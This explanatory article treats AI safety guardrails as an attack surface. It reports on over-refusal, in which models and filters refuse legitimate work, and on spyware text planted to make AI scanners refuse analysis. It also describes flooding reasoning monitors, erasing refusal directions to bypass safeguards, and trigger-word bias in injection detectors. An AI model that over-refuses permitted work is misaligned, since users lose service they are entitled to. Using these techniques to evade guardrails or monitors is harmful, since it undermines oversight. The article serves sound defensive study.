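# Safety guardrails as an attack surface: over-refusal and deliberately triggered refusals

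## Guardrails, false alarms and denial of service

Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware whose main file opens with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text doesn't affect how the spyware works. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, researchers at the security company Socket think the spyware's author probably wanted AI scanners to refuse to examine the file.

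Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain chemistry to a student, but some of the same information could help a poisoner. Developers therefore add guardrails, mechanisms that stop the system from handling content they judge harmful. A triggered guardrail produces a refusal, in which the model declines the task or a filter replaces its answer with a block message. Guardrails are also triggered when they shouldn't be. Anyone who learns what triggers them can make the system refuse another user's request by putting the right words into a document or file that the system will read.

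### Where guardrails sit

One kind of guardrail is built into the model. Developers train a model on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its own answers, which teaches it, among other things, to decline certain requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) call this safety alignment in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*. The model, rather than a separate program, produces the refusal word by word as it would an answer, and the refusal can depend on anything in the input.

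Classifiers are programs separate from the model. An input classifier checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. The simplest ones match text against a list of forbidden patterns. Others are themselves models. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model tuned to label a conversation safe or unsafe and to name the type of violation. Many classifiers compute a harm score and block whatever scores above a set threshold, regardless of what the model was about to say. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) saw a filter replace a half-finished, correct analysis of a malicious file with a refusal.

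It can be hard to tell from the outside how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the filter. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, including two agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code. For these two, a block on the provider's side, which appeared as an error message, produced 86 refusals across 66 runs. When the block cut an attempt short, the run counted as a failure, so the agents' scores measure the model and the filter together. The study does not estimate what the scores would have been without the block.

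Prompt injection detectors check the material a model takes in for signs of commands. A model that summarises a web page or searches a company's files reads text written by strangers, and some of that text may contain commands. Influencing a model through material it reads while working for someone else is called indirect prompt injection. It works because, as Cohen explains, the model takes its instructions and the file as one run of text and cannot reliably tell where one ends and the other begins. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, mention detectors built on DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model, and note that injections in harmless-looking language can evade such classifiers.

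The remaining kind of guardrail, the reasoning monitor, is used with agents, which can click, run code and send messages as well as answer questions. The monitor is a second language model that reads the task history and the agent's proposed action, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict of "allow" or "block". If the action is blocked, the agent stops or looks for another plan. According to Zhou and colleagues, such monitors have become the usual way to approve actions automatically in commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. In the designs they study, the monitor runs before every action and sees the raw web pages and files the agent has fetched, so text written by a stranger can reach the monitor as well as the agent.

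Zhang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and Cohen use "guardrail" only for checks separate from the model, not for trained refusals. The wider sense, which includes both, is more convenient for discussing attacks, since a person who can't get an answer loses the same thing either way. The distinction matters more for repairs, because an operator can replace a filter in an afternoon but can't do the same with a refusal trained into the model.

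### False alarms and missed attacks

A guardrail sorts requests and files into harmful and harmless. In security work, "positive" means that the alarm went off, so a false positive is a legitimate request or file that the guardrail blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through.

Over-refusal is a common kind of false positive in which the system refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. It can happen without an attacker. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations in which network defenders in an authorised competition asked language models for help, and found that the models refused 12.2% of them. Security work is especially prone to over-refusal because, as *Beyond Refusal* (2026) points out, defenders reviewing code use the same code and vocabulary that appear in requests for misuse.

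An attacker creates this resemblance on purpose. Zhang and colleagues formally define the attacker's goal as finding an addition that makes the guardrail block every request in a set of safe requests it would otherwise pass. Real attacks don't block every request, so the natural measure is the false positive rate under attack, which is the share of legitimate requests the guardrail blocks after the attacker adds content of their choice. The ordinary false positive rate is a poor guide to the rate under attack because it averages over what normal users write, and an attacker can choose text that no normal user would write.

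A check can also end without a verdict because it crashes, runs out of time or returns something the surrounding software can't interpret. Designers have to choose whether the system then fails open, letting the item through, or fails closed, blocking it. The same choice arises with electric door locks in a power cut, when a fire exit should unlock and a bank vault should stay locked. For guardrails, neither default is safe against someone who can cause the failure. Zhou and colleagues planted text that sent reasoning monitors into very long analyses. They point out that capping the monitor's output doesn't solve the problem, because when the cap is reached the system must either fail open and let unsafe actions through or fail closed and stop legitimate users from working.

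### What the attacker gains

Security engineers usually sort harms by which of three goals they violate. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something. Integrity means that nobody can tamper with a system or its data without permission. Availability means that people entitled to a service can use it when they need it. An attack on availability, called a denial of service, stops legitimate users from using the service and need not steal or alter anything.

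Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, linked two of these goals to the two kinds of classifier error. They count missed hostile input as a violation of integrity, because the attacker reaches whatever the classifier was protecting, and blocked harmless input as a violation of availability, because the classifier itself gets in the way of normal work.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should have stopped, so it depends on a false negative, while a provoked refusal depends on a false positive. Zhang and colleagues argue that research on language models had concentrated on jailbreaks and overlooked false positives. Making a guardrail stricter is a natural response to jailbreaks, but if the stricter guardrail blocks more text, refusals become easier to provoke.

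A jailbreaker is often the user, typing into their own chat window. An attacker who wants to trigger refusals gains nothing by doing it there, so they have to get text into someone else's request. Zhang and colleagues list some routes: a software flaw that lets the attacker edit the template a program wraps around each request, a malicious template that the victim installs, a compromised part of a larger agent system, or an insider who poisons the training data.

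One objection to the first of these is that someone who can already rewrite files on your computer could do more harm than making your chatbot unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues answer that the attack is stealthier than, say, shutting the program down. That's plausible for a patient saboteur, but it makes the threat seem rather niche. The objection is much weaker for systems that routinely read strangers' text, such as malware scanners and agents that browse the web, because the attacker doesn't need to break in.

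In the simplest case, the attack denies a user the service. Zhang and colleagues worry most about finance and healthcare, where a tool that keeps refusing could cost money or harm patients.

The spyware author instead wanted to keep the security check from returning a verdict. Cohen, writing about a closely related piece of malware, contrasts this approach with the older trick of planting a note to convince the scanner that the file is safe. Blocking the verdict helps the attacker if the software around the model treats "no answer" as "nothing found".

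A refusal of this sort is a false positive for the guardrail, because asking whether a file is dangerous is a legitimate request. If the pipeline fails open, the refusal also causes a false negative for the scanner as a whole, which lets the malware through. An availability attack on one layer has then become an integrity attack on the next. If the pipeline fails closed, the malware's author gains a delay at most, and has probably drawn a human analyst's attention to the file.

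### Older attacks of the same kind

Similar attacks work on systems without a language model. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong passwords, to stop people from guessing. MITRE's *CWE-645*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a famous example of how this can be abused on the auction site eBay. The site displayed the highest bidder's user name. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that name, lock the bidder out and place the winning bid. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, the matching entry in a catalogue of attacks, rates the required skill as low and says no programming is needed. It advises designers to consider how security features "can be misused and made to turn on themselves".

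A lockout follows a fixed rule, but when a filter learns from data, attackers can also corrupt what it learns. Barreno and colleagues (2010) call an attack causative if it tampers with the training data, and exploratory if it leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the finished classifier already makes. Either kind can target integrity or availability. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) had defined an availability attack as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. The 2010 definition, denial of service "usually via false positives", is the one that fits provoked refusals.

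*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack on programs that write their own blocking rules. Barreno and colleagues explain how it works on Autograph, a program built to stop computer worms. Autograph identifies infected machines by looking for ones that scan the network for others to infect. It then studies their traffic and writes rules to block anything similar. The attacker's machine scans the network so that Autograph marks it as infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate traffic to a chosen service. Autograph writes a rule against that traffic, which blocks the service's real users. In this causative availability attack, the defense itself causes the harm, as in an allergy.

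The best-measured early case is spam filtering. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by dividing the share of spam messages that contain it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. The filter then combines the scores of the most telling words into a score for the whole message. The attacker sends spam filled with ordinary words. The filter learns these emails as spam, which raises the scores of the ordinary words in them.

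This can happen quickly. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 5 of the spam and 25 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score, before SpamBayes applies smoothing, is 0.17. Once the filter has also trained on 101 attack emails that contain the word, the score rises to 0.81.

Nelson and colleagues used those proportions in their experiment. With 101 attack emails against a training set of 10,000, about 1%, accuracy fell so far that most users would have had no reason to keep the filter. As they acknowledge, that percentage somewhat understates the size of the attack because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the entire original collection. A narrower version of the attack blocked one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by filling the spam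 with words likely to appear in it. A well-informed attacker could keep the targeted message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

Both versions are causative availability attacks. As early as 2008, the broad version also aimed to make the victim give up and switch the filter off, which would let all the spam through.

Antivirus software provides an example of the exploratory form. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) recovered signatures, the byte patterns a scanner uses to recognise known malware, by altering bytes in malware samples and noting which changes stopped the scanner from detecting them. They then planted the signatures in harmless programs. On average, 68% of the implants set off the scanner, but the rate ranged from 95% for one product to 23% for another, which seemed to check the surrounding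 code.

A server logs the user name of every failed login, so someone guessing passwords can enter a malware signature as a user name. The antivirus program then mistakes the log for malware and deletes it, along with the evidence of the attack. Tools that read the log to block password guessers may also stop working. One email containing a signature could cause the antivirus program to delete the whole inbox of someone who uses the mail program Thunderbird. Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory in 2014, when the signature of an old virus turned up in the Bitcoin blockchain, the currency's shared transaction record, and Microsoft's scanner removed the file. Nobody established whether it was an attack.

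In 2010, Barreno and colleagues knew of few exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system. They suspected that an attacker with no control over training had easier ways to cause a denial of service. That seems right for a spam filter, which judges each message separately and so blocks only the malicious one. But a language model takes in the attacker's text together with the user's request, so one refusal blocks both. The antivirus attacks relied on the same kind of mixing. Thunderbird was vulnerable because it kept messages together in one file. Wressnegger and colleagues proposed, among other defences, storing content from different senders separately, as Apple Mail already did by keeping each email in its own file.

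## What sets off a refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, but these pairs don't mark which part of a request is harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deceit is objectionable, but training can also link the refusal to the request's polite opening, the mention of a video and the product endorsement. The model may then also refuse to help with an honest video.

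### Cue words in safety data

If the harmful examples share a few obvious words, a model can get nearly all of them right by reacting to those words, without learning anything about intent. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests for testing models, rely heavily on "triggering cues", expressions with openly negative or sensitive connotations. Some cues, such as "steal", sound bad on their own, while others, such as "without getting caught", are made of neutral words that signal bad intent only in combination. They argue that even minimally skilled attackers rarely write like this.

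The collections are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of each pair of requests and counted a request as unique if none of its scores reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates against 3.5% in its maths sample.

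They then had a language model reword the requests to remove the cues while keeping the harmful aim and the details, and sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. The models gave unsafe answers to an average of 3.9% of the AdvBench requests with the cues, and answers that were both unsafe and usable to 87.5% without them. On HarmBench the figure rose from 10.6% to 79.1%. On StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the method, it rose from 3.5% to 88.1%, with Claude Sonnet 4 replacing Sonnet 3.7.

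The rewording changed more than individual words, so the cues may not account for the whole jump. Golchin and Wetter also infer that developers' private training data relies on similar cues, because the rewording worked on every model they tried. That's plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they couldn't inspect the data. The experiment also shows that models often miss harmful requests that lack these cues, which doesn't establish that they refuse harmless requests that contain them.

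Xue and colleagues tested the harmless content of harmful training requests by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part and keep everything else. They call what remains a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o also wrote three looser paraphrases of each trigger. In this example, the last asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

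Next they took a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to remove its refusals, and trained it on the original harmful requests paired with refusals, plus ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Before this training, it refused 4% of the refusal triggers. After training in which the harmful examples had a fifth of the weight, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the loosest paraphrases. Refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the training examples, as you'd expect if the model had learned the wording. The same happened with Llama 2 under a somewhat different training method, where the refusal rate fell from 67% to 32%.

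When the training mix contained no ordinary instructions, the modified Llama 3 refused all of the triggers and 96% of the loosest paraphrases. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse anything.

Similarity to harmful examples can't fully explain these refusals, though. In another run, Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 generic instructions as the harmless share of the training data, and the resulting model refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. The training seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, as well as sensitive to particular wording. The researchers retrained small models on a narrow dataset and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The experiments are good evidence for how over-refusal can arise, but they don't measure how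 often commercial models over-refuse.

### Why correct labels don't prevent it

An obvious remedy for over-refusal is to train models on harmless requests that look alarming, each paired with a helpful answer. Models can still over-refuse after this training, and Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to work out why in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*.

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. For each example, the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to change each parameter to make the desired answer more likely. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradients from harmful examples closely resembled one another, so their effects added up over training, while gradients from alarming but harmless examples were less alike.

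The harmful examples also affect how the model treats the harmless ones. For a harmless prompt, define the refusal margin as

$$m = \log p(\text{refusal}) - \log p(\text{helpful answer}).$$

A larger *m* means that the model leans more towards refusing. A small training step on harmful examples changes the margin by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot \bar{g}_{\text{harm}}.$$

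Here η is the step size, and $\bar{g}_{\text{harm}}$ is the combined gradient of the harmful examples. $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients that the harmless prompt would produce if its target answer were a refusal or a helpful reply, respectively. The dot product is large when two gradients point the same way. Chen and colleagues found that the harmful gradient aligned more closely with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$, which makes the change positive. Each time the model is trained to refuse a harmful request, it therefore also becomes slightly more likely to refuse similar harmless ones. Training on the harmless request itself has the opposite effect, and over-refusal remains where that effect is too weak.

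*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. It tracks how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. Throughout safety training, this influence was particularly strong between toxic prompts and prompts that only looked toxic. The comparison used just 25 prompts of each type.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the activations, the numbers a model computes for each piece of text at each of its layers. At layer 13, harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones formed distinguishable groups, which increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. A plot can show only a few of the thousands of dimensions, so the overlap doesn't show the model has lost the information that separates the two kinds of request.

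### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a surprisingly simple way to control refusals through these activations. They worked with 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on a set of harmful instructions *H*, did the same for a set of harmless instructions *S*, and subtracted:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} a(x).$$

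Here *a(x)* is the model's activation on instruction *x* at a chosen layer and position in the text. The result, *r*, is the refusal direction. The models stopped refusing harmful instructions when the researchers erased this direction from the activations. When the researchers added it instead, replacing *a* with *a* + *cr* for some strength *c*, the models refused harmless instructions, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

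The question about yoga was still harmless, so a model can refuse a request that contains nothing harmful. Pushing its activations far enough along this direction is enough to cause a refusal. Someone who can only write text can't change the activations directly, but they can search for words that have a similar effect, either by hand or automatically.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later findings that complicate the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness, measured at the instruction, from one for refusal, measured just after it. A jailbroken model can answer a request while its activations still represent the request as harmful. Over-refusal may sometimes be the reverse, where a model refuses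 a request that its activations represent as harmless.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, such as refusing hate speech, declining to give professional advice and asking for missing information. The cosine similarity between directions (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, so they overlap but are clearly distinct. Yet adding any of them affected refusal rates in much the same way. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the models refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed how the refusal was worded.

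Removing the safety direction was more selective. Over-refusal fell almost to zero, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

All of these studies used transformers, the usual design for language models, in which a mechanism called attention relates words to each other. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, extended the work to state-space, recurrent and hybrid models, which pass information along differently. They found a rotation that aligned one model's activations with another's, and used a learned mapping between models to transfer the refusal direction. Removing the transferred direction made the second model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The effect was weaker in the recurrent model, but refusal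 doesn't seem to be specific to models that rely on attention.

Each layer computes a new output and adds it to a running total, called the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that a direction estimated from the new output controlled refusals, while one estimated from the residual stream did not. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Arditi and colleagues and of Joad and colleagues, who used the residual stream successfully. However, the tests differed, since Bosco and Srinivasan were trying to restore refusals on prompts designed to bypass them.

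Bosco and Srinivasan tested a detector that reads harmfulness from a model's activations, using harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording and structure. A classifier that used only surface features ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The detector did so 99% of the time, although its accuracy dropped to 78% on the hardest category of prompts when that category was left out of its training. The direction in the activations that best detected harm differed from the one that controlled refusals. So a model can often contain the information needed to tell two similar-looking requests apart and still refuse both.

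### Trigger words in separate filters

Prompt injection detectors have a similar problem with cue words. Many of the attacks they are trained on tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, so the detectors come to treat the word "ignore" as suspicious by itself. In an example from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), a programmer asked whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAIv2, then a leading open detector, gave most of its weight to "ignore" and labelled the question an attack.

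To measure this bias, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then picked words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The set has 339 prompts, 113 for each number of trigger words. Every prompt is harmless, so any prompt a detector flags is a false positive.

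The table gives their results, with accuracy on harmless prompts converted into false positive rates.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
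| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAIv2 shows the clearest trigger-word bias. It flagged harmless prompts about three times as often when they contained trigger words. The three detectors at the top of the table flagged most harmless prompts, with or without trigger words. Llama Guard 3 had a very low false positive rate but missed most attacks.

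InjecGuard, in the last row, is Li and Liu's own detector. Their first version caught 70% of attacks and wrongly flagged 25% of the innocent text in NotInject. They then added 435 examples of attacks hidden in emails, spreadsheets and other formats to a training set of about 77,000. This raised the detection rate to 76%, but it also raised the false positive rate on NotInject to 36%.

To correct this, Li and Liu fed the detector every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can't be an attack, so each one the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged words, then retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences included. The false positive rate on NotInject fell to 13%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly to 77%.

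This is an impressive result for so little extra data, but the test may overstate it. Li and Liu didn't train on NotInject, but they used the same model to write both the test prompts and the corrective sentences, so the two may share a style. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version, renames the detector and reports a relative improvement of 30.4% over the best existing model, compared with 30.8% in the preprint. The preprint's figure corresponds to a rise in average accuracy from 64% for ProtectAIv2 to 83%.

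Newer filters do much better on NotInject, although some still flag prompts more often when they contain more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite filter flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rate rose from zero to 3.5%. ShieldGemma and the study's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. These scores need the same caution as Llama Guard 3's, because a filter that doesn't check for injections can also avoid every false alarm on NotInject.

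A more direct test is to remove the trigger words and see what changes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 113 harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words. ProtectAIv2 flagged 54% of the prompts with the words and 24% without them. The rate for PromptGuard 2, the successor to the worst performer in the table, fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. Deepset's detector flagged nearly everything either way, so its rate barely changed, from 88% to 87%. The study describes these results as the effect of a "single" trigger word, although each prompt contained three.

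Its figure for LakeraGuard, 58.5% with the trigger words, also conflicts with Li and Liu's earlier test. Their overall rate of 12.4% amounts to 42 mistakes. Even if all 42 had been among the 113 prompts with three trigger words, the rate for those prompts would have been only 37%. LakeraGuard is a commercial product, so its maker may have changed it between the tests, or the two teams may have used different settings.

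Li and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, which train the language model itself to resist injections instead of adding a filter. Both methods made refusals depend on where a request appeared in the prompt. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ordinary Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Injected commands tend to come after the user's task in the training examples, so the model had apparently learned to treat whatever came second as an injection, and a document that a user asks about often comes second too.

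### Planted text and the user's request

In all of these tests, the suspicious words came from the person asking, but someone else planted the comment about weapons in the spyware. SC Media reports that the comment contains an instruction for a language model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. According to an analysis that Schneier on Security quotes, it also contains fake system instructions, and the disguised malicious code comes after it.

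Suppose a security analyst asks an AI tool whether a file is dangerous. The tool sends the question, followed by the start of the file, as one input. That part of the file contains a request for help with weapons. An input classifier gives the whole input a single score, and a high score is correct as a description of the text. If the input reaches the model, the model receives the same mixture, with wording that closely resembles the requests it learned to refuse.

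The score doesn't reflect who is asking for what. The analyst wants to know whether a file is safe, while the request for weapons help comes from the malware's author. The tool had the two texts separately, but a guardrail that receives only the joined text has to infer which part came from whom.

The block is a false positive if the guardrail is supposed to judge requests, but correct if it is supposed to judge text. A benchmark that labels passages of text as harmful or harmless would count the block as a success, so its false positive rate would not reflect the analysts who can't get their files checked.

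There is a reasonable case for judging the text as well as the task. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) argues that models should do so, just as a professional translator would refuse to translate harmful material. The study used a purpose-built set of 1,357 harmful entries in ten categories, which models received as part of ordinary tasks. The concern was that a model might faithfully translate dangerous instructions, or even expand on them.

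But translating dangerous instructions produces another set of dangerous instructions, while judging a file to be malware does not. The argument about translators therefore supports a narrower rule of refusing only when the answer would pass on the harm. Under that rule, the model should answer the analyst. As SC Media describes it, the planted text is a request for help rather than a set of instructions, so even a faithful summary would reveal little that is dangerous.

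Exempting pasted material altogether would create an easy jailbreak, because anyone could put their own question about weapons in a file and ask the model to "analyse" it. Checking the answer instead of the input avoids some of this difficulty, since a malware report needn't contain anything dangerous. But an accurate report may have to mention the planted text, which could set off an output classifier.

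Developers can also explain the distinction in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample wording that instructs a model to process supplied passages as content, not follow them as commands. A more cautious version adds that if the task itself would add harmful detail, the model should keep to generalities or decline only that part. This is close to the narrower rule. But as the title indicates, system prompts change how readily a model refuses more than they improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also can't help when a separate classifier blocks the input before it reaches the model.

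## How often guardrails refuse legitimate requests

Estimates of how often 2026 models refuse harmless requests range from zero to 91%, even when nobody is trying to provoke a refusal. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, but much of the rest arises because tests differ in their prompts, which guardrails are active and what counts as a refusal.

### Safe prompts that look unsafe

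Most chatbot requests look innocent, so a random sample of conversations would contain few refusals to study. Benchmark designers instead write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program that a careless reader could mistake for one about killing a snake.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, was the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) credits it with showing that models refuse plainly safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones.

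XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts built on the same templates as the safe ones, so testers report the share of each set that the model refuses. The unsafe set matters because a model can do well on the safe one by refusing almost nothing. For example, in *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, a retrained version of Qwen3.5-27B refused only 9 of the 250 safe prompts (3.6%), fewer than the original model. But it also refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 59% for the original.

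OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, expanded this kind of test to 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models from eight families, those with stronger safety alignment tended to refuse more legitimate requests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for newer ones.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) criticises both benchmarks for measuring false positives without measuring harmful answers. That seems unfair to XSTest, which includes 200 unsafe prompts, but it's a reasonable criticism of anyone who quotes only the false-positive rate. The study's audit of 21 models sorts every answer into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

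### Rates for current models

Developers publish their own refusal rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for five Claude models on prompts that deal with sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. The prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when Anthropic sent them through its programming interface without a system prompt. Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59%.

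The rates rose to 0.34%, 0.47% and 1.54% with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The same prompt also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled harmlessly from 94.7% to 99.5%. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models change from card to card as it updates the tests. This makes even two cards from the same company hard to compare.

These rates are very low, but Anthropic measured them without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as the classifiers around the model. Those safeguards greatly affected Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that someone might use the model to develop a biological weapon. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually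 passes it to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Outside testers encountered these classifiers immediately. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from two of these testers, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the model's launch card, highlighted a figure for Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The table shows these figures alongside the results from Anthropic's September card.

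| Tester | What the tester counted for Claude Fable 5 | Classifiers active? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no system prompt | Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects | No | 0.01% |
| Anthropic, claude.ai system prompt | Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects | No | 0.59% |
| Artificial Analysis | Fallbacks on a broad set of work tasks | Yes | About 8% |
| Anthropic, via Digital Applied | Terminal-Bench attempts with a safety refusal partway through | Yes | 20.9% |
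| Vals AI | Refusals of biology and cybersecurity questions | Yes | Nearly 100% |

All five figures can be right because refusal rates vary by topic. Someone who never asks about biology or security might go months without a refusal, while a virologist could hardly use the model. In the launch card, Anthropic described over-refusal as very low but limited that statement to prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity.

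The figures also don't all use the same definition of a false positive. Anthropic uses the term for blocked requests that a classifier isn't meant to block. Its classifiers on Fable 5 are meant to block professional virology, so a virologist's blocked question doesn't count as a false positive, even though the virologist would consider it legitimate. Falling back to a weaker model is milder than a flat refusal, because the user still gets an answer.

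In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same reduction for medical and biology questions at the September release, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. These reductions don't tell a biologist how often to expect a fallback, because that also depends on how many questions the old classifier stopped. An 85% cut would leave 12 fallbacks per 100 biology questions if the old classifier stopped 80, but only 3 if it stopped 20. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page for the November model still warns that the system reroutes many biology and cybersecurity queries.

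OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks and gave them to models from different developers. The tasks in each set are much the same except for the target protein. For example, one set asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version, the target is EGFR, a human protein. In the borderline version, it comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use version, it is a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. A model that refuses the benign version can't be reacting to a dangerous target.

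The researchers ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models in May 2026, and a panel of three other language models classified the answers. The table shows selected results from the project's website, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% |
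| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% |

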